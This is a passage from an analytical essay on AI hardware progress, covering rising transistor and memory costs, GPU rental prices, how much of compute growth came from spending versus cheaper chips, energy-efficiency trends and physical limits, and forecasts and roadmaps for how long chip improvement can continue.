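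The next step, from N2 to A14, looks better only because the figures are less certain. The News International's *TSMC, Apple eye 1.4nm chips as costs surge ahead of 2028* gives an estimate of $45,000 for an A14 wafer, 50% more than for N2. With about 25% more transistors in the same area, each transistor would cost about 20% more (1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2). But the $45,000 figure may not be for A14. It appeared earlier in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* as a rumour that named no process. The article described A16 as the most likely candidate because it was too soon to discuss prices for A14. A16 is a version of N2, so if its density is much the same, the cost per transistor would rise by nearly 50%.

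In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) models the cost of manufacturing a billion transistors on one large AI die, which is better evidence than a leaked price. He estimates about $5.40 on N5 and roughly $11 on A16, with a plausible range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens. He finds that the cost per transistor was almost flat through N3E and then began to rise. He is more confident in this trend than in the exact costs.

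Bajarin first points to the cost of factories. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion to build for N5 and costs an estimated $28 to 30 billion for N2 and A16. At the last major transition, manufacturers could reuse 60 to 70% of their equipment, but N2's new transistor design and A16's backside power supply make much of it obsolete. Large dies are also more likely to contain a fault, so a bigger share of each wafer is wasted. The model is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it. It also comes from the same analyst as the older wafer prices, so the two are not independent. But the leaked N2 price also suggests that the economic version of Moore's law has stalled, with a transistor on the newest process probably no longer costing less than one on the process it replaces.

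### Why chips can still improve per dollar

Price-performance grew by 40 to 50% a year even though transistors stopped getting cheaper, for two reasons. Designers get more arithmetic from each transistor, mainly through matrix circuits, and the silicon that does the arithmetic makes up very little of an AI chip's price.

Epoch AI breaks down what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on components. The logic dies account for only 13 to 14%. The largest item is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Its share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The share for packaging, which joins dies and memory into one unit, fell from 19% to 15%.

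Components in turn make up only about a quarter of what buyers pay for chips. Epoch AI puts spending on components at $52 billion in 2025, and its quarterly figures for chip sales add up to about $196 billion for that year, though the two datasets don't cover exactly the same companies. The rest of the price covers design, software and profit. Bajarin puts gross margins on GPUs at around 75 per cent, which is consistent with this split.

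Logic dies therefore make up about 4% of the price of an AI chip. If the cost of a transistor doubled, as it does in Bajarin's model between N5 and A16, passing on the whole increase would raise the chip's price by about 4%. Rising transistor costs are therefore not yet an obstacle to better price-performance. They would become one if competition brought prices close to the cost of production, because further improvement would then have to come from production itself. Buyers might also one day benefit from lower margins, but prices could fall by a factor of four at most before sellers lost money on components. That would be a one-time gain, equal to about three and a half years of progress at 49% a year.

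### Memory prices and rents in 2025 and 2026

Memory has a much larger effect on price than logic. It makes up about 63% of component costs, or a sixth of what buyers pay, and each new chip has more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200. Total spending on components rose by $30 billion between 2024 and 2025, about $20 billion of it from high-bandwidth memory.

Ordinary memory, which the servers around the chips need in large amounts, also became far more expensive. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, forecast that contract prices for DDR5, the standard type in servers, would reach about five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026, and that prices for LPDDR5, which uses less power, would reach about four times theirs. Server makers raised the prices of AI servers by more than their own costs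 had gone up, and some operators postponed or dropped their plans. Epoch's 49% doesn't include these increases because it stops at the end of 2025 and counts the price of the chip without the server.

GPU rents also rose. Many AI companies rent GPUs by the hour from cloud providers, usually under contracts of several months or years. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month, found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38% in five months, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. If new chips offer 49% more computation per dollar each year, we would expect the rent of an old chip to fall by about a third a year. Someone renting H100s to run an unchanged model would get 28% less computation for the same money in March than in October.

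SemiAnalysis predicted that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall. The firm sells price data and helps customers find GPUs, so it is hardly neutral, but other records also show prices rising. Tunguz, an investor, reports that spot rents (paid without a long contract) for Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks of spring 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026) found higher list prices for the H100 at several providers in October.

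*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the posted prices of 75 providers over a longer period. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price of GPUs released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for older ones fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The median for GPUs released since 2024 rose from $2.12 to $5.45. The last increase overstates the rise for any one chip, because the mix of GPUs on offer changes from month to month.

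The rental prices reflect a scarcity that more factories may end. But they show that when demand grows faster than supply, renters can go a year or more without benefiting from progress in chips. Owners who had already bought their hardware were unaffected.

### How much of the growth companies bought

The computation a developer can buy equals spending multiplied by computation per dollar. If spending doubles in a year and computation per dollar rises by half, computation triples. A fast rise in computation can therefore come from better chips, larger budgets, or both, but only better chips help a developer whose budget stays the same.

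*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to separate the effect of higher spending from that of cheaper computation. The paper covers 500 AI supercomputers, which are large installations of AI chips on a single site, and fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Their peak performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The cost of their hardware, including servers and networking but not the building, grew by a factor of 1.9 a year after inflation.

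Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 gives 1.32, so computation per dollar improved by about 32% a year, close to Rahman's 30%. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth (ln 1.9 / ln 2.5 = 0.70), and more computation per dollar accounts for the other 30%.

Pilz and colleagues give another breakdown, which seems to attribute more of the growth to better chips. The number of chips in a leading supercomputer and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, which looks like an even split. The two breakdowns are consistent because chips became more expensive. If total cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and the number of chips by 1.6, the cost per chip, including its share of the other equipment, rose by about 19% a year. Part of the improvement in each chip therefore also came from higher spending.

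Summit, a US government supercomputer that led the field in 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Colossus, which the AI company xAI was running by March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion. It was over 50 times as fast as Summit and 35 times as expensive. This comparison probably understates the improvement in price-performance, since public buyers often get discounts. Many of the cost figures are also rough, and Pilz and colleagues expect them to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90% of cases. They estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. However, an error that affects all years equally doesn't change the estimate of how much growth came from spending and how much from better chips.

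Epoch AI's figures for chip sales provide another check, covering most AI chips sold worldwide, not only those in the largest machines. Quarterly spending rose 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Computation per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so buyers acquired about 40 times as much computing performance per quarter. On the logarithmic measure, the rise in spending accounts for three-quarters of that growth.

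The share of growth explained by cheaper computation has not risen since then. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, Anthropic's spending on computing was quadrupling each year as of November 2026, and OpenAI's was tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that pace, even a 49% yearly gain in price-performance would contribute little more than a fifth of the growth in Anthropic's computation, and it may have contributed less because rents were rising.

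These percentages divide the growth between two factors, but they don't show what would have happened if chips had stopped improving, because the factors affect each other. Companies might have spent less if each dollar had bought less, or they might have spent more to make up for it. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which better machines produced more useful AI, which attracted customers and further investment. If so, better chips caused some of the spending.

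### If spending stops growing

Growth in spending has to slow eventually. If the trends in the supercomputer study continue, the leading machine of 2030 will have hardware worth about $200 billion. Pilz and colleagues think that sum is attainable, given what large technology companies have announced, and expect electricity to be the harder limit. Five more years of growth at 1.9 times a year would bring a single machine's cost to about $5 trillion.

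Suppose, then, that budgets stay where they are and only the chips improve. Computation would still grow exponentially, at a much lower rate.

| Growth in computation | Time to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| 5 times a year, the upper end for the largest training runs | 1.4 years |
| 2.5 times a year, leading supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 | 2.5 years |
| 49% a year, flat spending at the 2023–2025 trend | 5.8 years |
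| 30% a year, flat spending at the older estimate | 8.8 years |

The slowdown would be gradual, because chips stay in use for several years. After a period of very fast growth, most of a company's chips are recent purchases. If it then spends the same amount each year, its stock keeps growing until it retires chips as fast as it buys them. If spending had grown 2.7 times a year, about the pace of the chip sales, and chips last four years, the stock of computing power would grow about sixfold in the three years after spending levels off, compared with 3.3 times from better chips alone. After that, computing power would grow only as fast as the chips improve.

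The effect on AI progress would depend on how capability responds to computation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using a measure called the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

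Their model has two equations. In the first, the horizon Y depends on training computation C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(AC)

Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Here E is the computation that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much more experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower growth in computation therefore slows progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Since both the horizon and computation had grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that their growth rates are proportional, so if computation grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

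They applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, as reported in the press. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate and that growth after 2030 would continue at its 2029–2030 pace. In this scenario, computation follows its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. The dates are based on the average trend in task horizons from 2019 to 2025, and would be earlier if horizons are now growing faster.

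In this forecast, spending keeps growing, but more slowly. If spending were flat, computation would grow only as fast as price-performance. Whitfill and colleagues note that OpenAI's computation and the horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so in their model the horizon would double about as often as computation does. With price-performance rising 49% a year, the horizon would double every 21 months instead of every seven. A hundredfold increase in the horizon would take nearly 12 years instead of four, and more than 17 years if price-performance rose by only 30% a year.

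The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models whose members differ mainly in size, so the algorithms stay the same while computation varies. Ten times the training computation gave about 2.8 times the horizon. On logarithmic scales the relationship was nearly a straight line, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. In a version of the forecast that allows for this flattening, AI capable of week-long tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

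The more debatable assumption is that experiments, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limit algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of computation then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the main model assumes that AI systems won't do the research themselves and improve algorithms quickly without more computation. If they did, the forecast would hold only until they started.

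## Energy per operation, and the distance to physical limits

A machine's operations per second equal its power in watts (joules per second) multiplied by its operations per joule. With a fixed power supply, speed can therefore grow only as fast as energy efficiency. Running an unchanged AI sixteen times as fast on the same 100 megawatts requires chips that perform sixteen times as many operations per joule, even if the chips are free.

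### How tight the power limit is

Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that running an H100 at its rated 700 watts for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the chip's price at the time. (CMOS is the type of transistor circuit used in nearly all current processors.) According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, so the full electricity bill per chip is closer to $7,500.

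That share will grow if chips get cheaper faster than they get more energy-efficient. With price-performance rising 49% a year, energy efficiency rising 40%, and electricity prices constant, the cost of power relative to hardware doubles in about eleven years. If efficiency stopped improving, the cost of electricity for each operation would limit how far its total cost could fall, however cheap the chips became.

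Getting enough power to one site is harder than paying for it. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months, from 13 megawatts for Summit in 2019 to about 300 for Colossus in 2025. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency 1.34-fold, so on a logarithmic scale, better efficiency accounted for about a third of the growth and more power for the rest. If these trends hold, the leading machine of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts.

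The largest US power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Ostrovsky expects AI companies to get around this limit by linking several data centres, and thinks US supply will probably keep up with demand because operators who can afford the chips can afford the power.

The power available to the whole industry is still growing, but it is fixed for an owner with one building and one grid connection. A single chip can also use only so much power, because it must stay cool. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) warned that chips with many processors would reach a limit on total power within a few years. Nvidia has since raised that limit to over a kilowatt for its best GPU.

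### Efficiency trends since 1946

Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, assembled the longest record of computing's energy efficiency. It runs from ENIAC, an electronic computer announced in 1946, to the PCs and servers of 2009. They measured efficiency as computations per kilowatt-hour at full load. Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years over the whole record. It doubled faster, every 1.35 years, in the vacuum-tube era up to 1958, so the improvement began before transistors started shrinking.

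Koomey and colleagues expected this pace to continue, but it had already slowed, which was hard to see in a series covering so many years. Koomey reported in *Our article, "Efficiency's brief reprieve", is in IEEE Spectrum this month* (2015) that peak efficiency had doubled only every 2.7 years after 2000. Dennard scaling ended during those years.

AI chips have improved faster than that, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which covers the leading GPUs and Google's TPUs. In 16-bit matrix arithmetic, the H100 performs a peak of 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, and Meta's AI chip, MTIA, a peak of 2.1 × 10^12.

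Pilz and colleagues calculated the efficiency of whole installations by dividing a supercomputer's peak 16-bit performance by the peak power of the entire data centre, including cooling. Efficiency rose 34% a year (90% interval 25 to 43%), almost entirely because owners installed newer chips. Better cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5% a year and have little room for further improvement. Where owners had not reported their power use, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from the number and type of chips, so their result is not a fully independent check on the trend for chips.

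Energy efficiency improved less between the two best-known machines in the data, Summit and Colossus, than the fitted trend predicts. Colossus needed 23 times as much power as Summit and was a little over 50 times as fast, so it did somewhat more than twice as much work per joule. Growth of 34% a year over the six years between them would have given a factor of nearly six. A fit to 57 machines is better evidence than a comparison of two, but the difference is large enough to make the 34% look uncertain.

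| What was measured | Yearly gain | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers of all kinds, 1946–2009 | 56% | 1.57 years | 83× |
| Computers after 2000 | 29% | 2.7 years | 13× |
| Leading AI chips | 40% | 2.1 years | 29× |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 34% | 2.4 years | 19× |

### The chips of 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Epoch AI still puts growth in operations per joule at roughly 40% a year, but Nvidia's newest chips match that rate only by using shorter number formats. Nvidia's best GPU of 2025, the Blackwell Ultra, is rated at 1,100 watts and performs 2.3 × 10^12 operations per joule in 16-bit matrix arithmetic at that power. That is 1.6 times the figure for the H100, which came out about three years earlier, so efficiency grew by 17% a year. Growth of 40% a year would have given a factor of 2.7.

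Operations per joule rise about 4.5-fold from the H100 to the B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, if each chip instead uses the shortest format it supports, which is 8 bits on the H100 and 4 bits on the B300. One generation of chips from one company is weak evidence for a slowdown, but an owner who keeps running the same model in 16-bit arithmetic has recently gained much less per joule than the headline trend suggests.

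Data centres seem to have improved more than the chips alone. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the capacity of Colossus 2, owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, at 1.5 million H100s and says that the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt. If Colossus 2 draws that much, it needs about 670 watts to do the work of one H100, compared with 1,500 watts at the first Colossus less than two years earlier, and would do about 2.2 times as much work per joule. This probably overstates the improvement, because Epoch AI ranks recent data centres by the power of their computing equipment, which leaves out cooling.

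Nvidia claims far larger gains in *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*. It says that Blackwell delivers up to 50 times as much throughput per megawatt as the H100's generation when running the language model DeepSeek-R1, and that its next platform, Vera Rubin, delivers up to 10 times as much as Blackwell. These figures can't be used to extend a series of operations per joule, because they count the model's output instead of arithmetic operations and so include gains from faster memory and better links between chips.

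### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be either 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 in both cases, so the memory has half as many possible states as before. This lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least the same amount. At temperature T, that requires heat of at least

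E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit.

An H100 at 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule uses about 0.7 picojoules per operation, some 250 million times Landauer's limit. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would take 57 years to close that gap. But this compares a whole operation with the erasure of a single bit. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, about a tenth of which switch during each operation. The number of transistors grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800, of which about 480 switch.

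A switch that used only kT ln 2 would also be useless, because random thermal motion would keep flipping it. Ho and colleagues think storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. At 10 to 100 times Landauer's limit, an operation with 480 switches would use between 1.4 × 10^-17 and 1.4 × 10^-16 joules. These two corrections alone reduce the gap from a factor of 250 million to between 5,000 and 50,000.

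Moving the numbers takes energy too. A wire, like a transistor's gate, has capacitance that a signal has to charge. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire on a chip stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022, so smaller transistors save energy on wiring mainly by making the wires shorter.

Ho and colleagues collected approximate figures for current hardware. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6, and reading one bit from separate memory chips takes about 5. Reading a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as the arithmetic. The H100 can average 0.7 picojoules per operation only because, in matrix multiplication, it uses each number many times after fetching it.

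### How far conventional chips can go

Ho and colleagues combine these costs in a model of the most efficient CMOS chip that anyone could build. The energy of an operation is

E = QN + CLNV²

where Q is the energy per transistor switch, N the number of switches per operation, C the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the length of wire that each switch has to charge, and V the supply voltage. They leave out leakage, because newer transistor designs have reduced it by orders of magnitude. For each quantity they choose a range of values that might be possible at the limit.

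| Quantity | Range at the limit | On current chips |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | 10^-16 joules or more |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | up to about 15,000, for 16 bits on an H100 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads | 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Length of wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | about 240 nanometres |
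| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | about 0.7 volts |

If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching and charging the wires each take about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges, which shows how the uncertainties combine. The geometric mean of their results was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule in 4-bit arithmetic. A 16-bit multiplier is about 16 times as large as a 4-bit one, so dividing by 16 gives 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

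The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction. Ho and colleagues summarise the remaining room for improvement as 50 to 1,000 times. Earlier estimates were much higher. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that computers which switch by moving electrons could become 10^11 times as efficient. Koomey and colleagues estimated that efficiency had improved by a factor of only 40,000 by 2009, which would have left a factor of 2.5 million. One reason to prefer Ho and colleagues' lower range is that analyses that count only the energy used to switch transistors leave out the energy used in the wires.

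The limit may still be too high for AI chips, because Ho and colleagues consider mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, while a real chip also has to fetch data from memory. On the other hand, the conversion from 4 bits to 16 assumes that a 4-bit operation uses a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, and on the Blackwell Ultra B300 it uses more than a sixth. The chip's efficiency is therefore below the limit by a factor of about 130 in 16-bit arithmetic, but about 370 in 4-bit arithmetic.

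### How many years that leaves

At 40% a year, a 207-fold improvement takes 16 years. Conventional chips would therefore reach the limit around 2038, counting from the H100's release in 2022.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 50 times | 207 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, leading AI chips | 12 years | 16 years | 21 years |
| 34%, AI supercomputers | 13 years | 18 years | 24 years |
| 17%, H100 to Blackwell Ultra in 16-bit arithmetic | 25 years | 34 years | 44 years |

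A factor of 207 is between seven and eight doublings. The sixteenfold speedup in Bostrom's example needs four, so physics probably allows an unchanged AI to gain that much on a fixed power supply without a new kind of chip. At an improvement of 40% a year, that speedup would take a little over eight years. After that, the same supply could not support many more doublings.

An industry roadmap from 2022, which Ho and colleagues use for the pessimistic end of their ranges, projects that chips in 2037 will have a supply of 0.6 volts, transistor gates only a fifth closer together than today, and wires with the same capacitance per metre. With those values and 300 switches per operation, the formula gives about eleven times the efficiency of the H100, or a gain of 17% a year over the fifteen years from 2022. Assuming 100 switches instead of 300 would triple the efficiency. Still, the result suggests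 that most of the 207-fold gain depends on lower voltages and shorter wires than the roadmap projects for 2037.

The limit is much higher for an owner whose power supply can grow. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year-long training run at the limiting efficiency, using as much energy as the world consumed in 2021, could perform about 10^35 operations, roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

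### What chip designers would have to add

Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC expects logic circuits for high-performance chips to become 2.3 times as energy-efficient between its N3P and A12 processes. N3P is an improved version of N3, and A12, planned for 2029, is a version of A14 with power supplied from the back of the chip. If about five years separate the two, efficiency would grow by 18% a year. Growth of 40% a year would give a factor of 5.4 over the same period, so chip designers would have to contribute the remaining factor of 2.3.

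They would probably need to contribute more, because TSMC's figure already includes some improvements in circuit design. It also covers only logic. For on-chip memory, TSMC claims a 24% gain in energy efficiency from N2 to A14, about half its most favourable figure for logic.

Designers have room for a gain of that size. If arithmetic takes about 0.15 picojoules of the H100's 0.7 picojoules per operation, the rest goes to moving data, control circuits and other overhead. Removing all of that overhead would make the chip nearly five times as efficient with the same transistors. Designers can remove part of it by placing memory closer to the arithmetic circuits, or by building larger matrix circuits that share control logic. A 2.3-fold gain would use about half of this room on a logarithmic scale, so design could make up the difference for roughly ten years at most. Shorter number formats could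 extend that a little.

### Reversible, optical and analogue hardware

The limit that Ho and colleagues calculate applies only to conventional digital chips. Reversible circuits avoid erasing intermediate results, so Landauer's limit does not apply to those steps. They can also, in principle, recover the energy stored in a transistor instead of turning it into heat. Optical links carry data as light, so they do not have to charge a long wire for every bit. Analogue circuits represent a number by a continuous quantity such as a voltage, so they can multiply with many fewer transistors than a digital multiplier uses.

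*Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), from Sandia National Laboratories, presents reversible circuits as a possible way past the practical limits that conventional chips are approaching. Ho and colleagues consider such circuits very hard to build in digital CMOS, partly because engineers would have to redesign them so that signals arrive at the same time. The efficiency gains that Epoch AI and Pilz and colleagues measured came from conventional chips, so extrapolating those gains cannot show when any of these alternatives could replace conventional chips.

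## How long chip progress can continue, and what sustains it

Chips could stop improving for other reasons before they reach the limit on energy efficiency, so that limit alone isn't enough to predict how long progress will last. To put dates on future progress, a forecaster can extend the past trend, model how far transistors and chips can still change, or add up what manufacturers plan to build.

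### Extending the past trend

Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates growth at 36% a year. If that rate held, a chip released in 2036 would perform about 20 times as many 16-bit operations per second as one released in 2026.

Extrapolating from past growth requires no theory of why chips improve, and it has worked very well for transistor counts. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. The count doubled about every two years for half a century, and nobody in 1972 could have modelled all the inventions behind that growth.

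But a trend line doesn't show when the trend will end. By 2003, Intel's clock frequencies had grown steadily for seventeen years, and someone extending that trend would have predicted another 200-fold rise by 2020. Clock speeds have hardly risen since 2003.

### A forecast from the size of the transistor

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to work out an end date. Their forecast, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They began with 21 features of each GPU and found that two of them, the number of cores (the small processors that work in parallel) and the process size in nanometres, account for 95% of the variation in 32-bit performance on a logarithmic scale. Their equation for P, the number of operations per second, is

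log P = 10.07 + 0.92 log(cores) − 0.40 log(process size)

with logarithms to base 10. Doubling the number of cores raises performance by a factor of about 1.9, and halving the process size adds a factor of 1.3. In the data, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and the process size halved every 4.8 years.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu then set limits on how small transistors can get and how few each core can have. They assumed that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, the width of one part of a 2020 laboratory prototype and not much more than that of a silicon atom, and that shrinking will probably stop between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. After that, designers can still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors, until the cores become too simple to perform well. The lowest number of transistors per core in the data was 600,000 among all GPUs and about 2.4 million among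 those used for machine learning.

Across 1,000 runs of the model with different values for the limits, the median predictions are that transistors will stop shrinking in 2030 and GPUs will stop improving in 2033. The predicted plateau begins between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic without matrix circuits.

The dates are less certain than that range suggests. They are based on the best GPUs, whose performance doubled every 2.7 years. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used the median GPU, which improved faster, the model projected that progress would end in 2039. They trust this projection less because the median GPU may have been catching up with the best. The model also leaves out stacked chips and doesn't account separately for heat.

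We can now check the forecast against four years of new GPUs. The table uses published specifications from AMD (2024) for its first two GPUs, from AMD for the MI350X and from Nvidia for Rubin, and Epoch AI's figures for Blackwell Ultra.

| GPU | Released | 32-bit, general circuits | 16-bit, matrix circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 4.8 × 10^13 | 3.8 × 10^14 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
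| AMD MI350X | 2025 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 8 × 10^13 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^15 |

In 2023, the MI300X passed the lower end of the predicted range for the ceiling, years before the predicted plateau. It is 3.4 times as fast as the MI250X in 32-bit arithmetic. A factor of 2 came from a redesign that lets each compute unit perform 256 operations per clock cycle instead of 128. The model has no variable for this kind of improvement.

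No later chip in the table beats the MI300X in 32-bit arithmetic, but the last column shows that chips still improved at 16-bit matrix arithmetic, so this is not the predicted plateau arriving early. From the MI300X to the MI350X, 32-bit performance fell by 12% while 16-bit matrix performance rose by 76%. AMD, like Nvidia, apparently gave priority to the circuits that AI models use. The forecast could still turn out to be right about 32-bit arithmetic, since its upper end is six times the performance of the fastest chip here, but 32-bit arithmetic is no longer a good measure of hardware for AI.

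Process size has also become a poor input to the model. Between N2 in late 2025 and A14 in 2028, the nominal size falls from 2 nanometres to 1.4, close to the pace in the model. If those were real lengths, twice as many transistors would fit in the same area. But TSMC claims that logic density will rise by over 20%, according to TechNode's *TSMC to begin production of next-gen A14 1.4nm process in 2028* (2025).

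Manufacturers have also added transistors by putting more than one die in a GPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies. The H100 of 2022 had 80 billion on one. Transistors per GPU therefore quadrupled in four years, but transistors per die only doubled.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu think that making GPUs larger does little to increase operations per dollar, because larger GPUs cost more. In the LessWrong comments on *Predicting GPU Performance*, they explain that they first wanted to forecast operations per dollar but found it hard to estimate how prices would change.

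Other estimates of how much room for progress remains vary widely, depending on which improvements the forecaster includes. Epoch AI cites one analysis in which transistor density could rise another 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works, and a 2020 analysis by Ajeya Cotra in which the price of computation falls about a millionfold before levelling off. The two do not contradict each other, because Cotra also counted specialised chips and economic efficiency.

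### What TSMC plans to build by 2029

A roadmap covers only what engineers already expect to be able to make. TSMC (2026) announced most of the plans below in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) adds the new date for A16. Package sizes are given in multiples of a reticle, the area a printing machine can expose at once, which is 858 square millimetres.

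| Year | Manufacturing processes | Packages |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | N2, already in production | 5.5 reticles, already in production |
| 2027 | A16 | |
| 2028 | A14 and N2U | 14 reticles, with about 10 large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory |
| 2029 | A13, a version of A14 that takes up 6% less area, and A12 | More than 14 reticles; a 40-reticle system on a wafer; A14 dies stacked on A14 dies |

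The combined gains from A14 and A13 would fit about 28% more logic into the same area than N2 does (1.20 / 0.94 = 1.28). Doubling every two years from the start of N2 production would more than triple density by mid-2029. TSMC also has no plans before 2030 to use High-NA EUV, a newer printing machine that can draw finer lines, so it does not seem to be preparing for a sudden jump in density.

The packages grow much faster. The 14-reticle package would have two and a half times the area of today's largest and hold five times as many large compute dies as Rubin. But five times as many dies need roughly five times as much silicon and much more power. The roadmap would therefore greatly increase computation per package, with a smaller improvement per dollar or per joule.

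These dates are fairly reliable for the next two or three years. TSMC (2025) announced A14 for 2028 and has kept to that date, but A16 has slipped to 2027.

Long lead times let the industry see a little further ahead. In July 2026, TSMC's chairman C. C. Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build factories for it and reach high-volume production, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). A process due to reach high volume in 2032 must therefore already be in development or about to enter it. If research on it failed, the industry would probably know years before chip buyers noticed.

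### How earlier forecasts turned out

Bostrom used a mixture of these methods in 1998. He expected the industry to reach "the physical limit of present silicon technology" in about 2007, but he did not expect progress to stop there. He wrote that Moore's law had already survived the changes from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors, and then to integrated circuits, and he listed candidates for the next change.

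The date was a good guess. Dennard scaling ended at about that time, and in 2007 Intel had to replace the traditional insulator in its transistors because it could not make the old one any thinner. Progress continued, as Bostrom expected, partly because manufacturers adopted several of his candidate technologies, including larger wafers, stacked chips, many processors working in parallel and, after a long delay, printing with extreme ultraviolet light. Other candidates, such as gallium arsenide and quantum transistors, never replaced silicon in processors.

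He judged that Moore's law would lose its predictive power after about fifteen years, in 2012. The speed of a single processor, which he was writing about, stopped doubling every 18 months well before that, in the mid-2000s, while transistor counts and computing power per dollar kept growing long after 2012.

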